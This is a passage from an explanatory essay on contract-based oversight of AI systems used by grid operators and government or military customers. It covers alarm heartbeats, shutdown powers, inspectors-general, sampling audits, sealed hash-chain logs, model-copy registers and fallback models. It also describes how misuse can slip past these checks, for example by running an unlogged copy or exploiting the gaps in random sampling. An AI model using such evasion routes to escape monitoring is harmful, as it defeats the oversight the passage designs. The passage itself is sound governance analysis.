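A grid operator's contract should therefore treat a loss of signal from the AI system as an emergency. The system can send a signal every few seconds to a separate device, which sounds an alarm in the control room if the signal stops. The contract should also forbid maintenance on the main system and its backup at the same time. The vendor should not have a remote kill switch, because that would add another way to cause the FirstEnergy failure. If the vendor discovers a dangerous fault, it should phone the control room, where someone can see what depends on the system at that moment.

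The EU AI Act classes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. From December 2027, the grid operator will therefore have legal duties on oversight and logs to back up its contract, but a military customer will not.

### Four substitutes for the vendor's controls

The easiest option is to give the customer the power to shut the system down, because the customer already controls the machines and need not fear outside interference. This works well for faults, since the customer wants a faulty system to stop, but it doesn't protect against forbidden uses, which may have been ordered by the same official who controls the shutdown. To guard against those uses, the contract could also give the power to an official outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US government department. That official could suspend one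 use, such as searches of data on Americans, and leave everything else running.

Cleared inspectors are the best available replacement for the vendor's own monitoring. They need to be free to choose what they examine, because random sampling alone could miss serious misuse. By the calculation used for the agency's tests, inspectors could find no violations in 3,000 sampled records even if almost 1,000 of a million monthly requests were forbidden, enough for a small surveillance project. They should therefore also search by database and by office, starting with those that hold information about Americans.

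The inspector's report to the vendor might state only whether the customer complied with each limit and, if not, whether the violation has stopped. That reveals almost nothing about operations, so the customer has little reason to refuse it. The two sides should choose the inspector jointly and fix the length of the appointment in advance, so that neither can remove an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

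Sealed logs use the hash chain described earlier to protect evidence that outsiders can't yet read. At the end of each day, someone prints the latest 64-character hash and hands it to a court or the inspector general's office. A year's hashes fill about ten pages and reveal none of the log's contents. If a dispute arises years later, a cleared judge can open the log and check that nobody has rewritten it. Deliveries should follow a fixed schedule, because extra ones during a crisis would reveal that something was going on.

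A sealed log can still be incomplete, because an office that wants to hide a project can run it on another copy of the model with logging turned off. The contract can require a register of every installed copy, which the inspector can compare with the machines in the building. Even so, a customer determined to cheat on its own network will probably succeed for a while. Sealed logs add a lasting risk of discovery, which matters to officials who expect to face a new administration or a congressional inquiry.

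The fourth substitute is a tested fallback, and the Pentagon's 180-day removal deadline gives an idea of its value. If an authority banned the model behind the benefits agent and the agency took 180 days to replace it, caseworkers would have to decide every claim for about 125 working days. That would cost €2.5 million, more than two years' fees, so a tested second model looks cheap by comparison.

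A military customer can do the same inside its own network by installing models from two developers and testing them on the same tasks. It then depends less on either developer's opinions about war, and can agree to one developer's limits because it has another lawful option for work outside them. The developer can hold to its limits without putting anyone in danger. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from". If one of them had been ready to take over Claude's work the next morning, the two limits would have been an ordinary reason to buy elsewhere.
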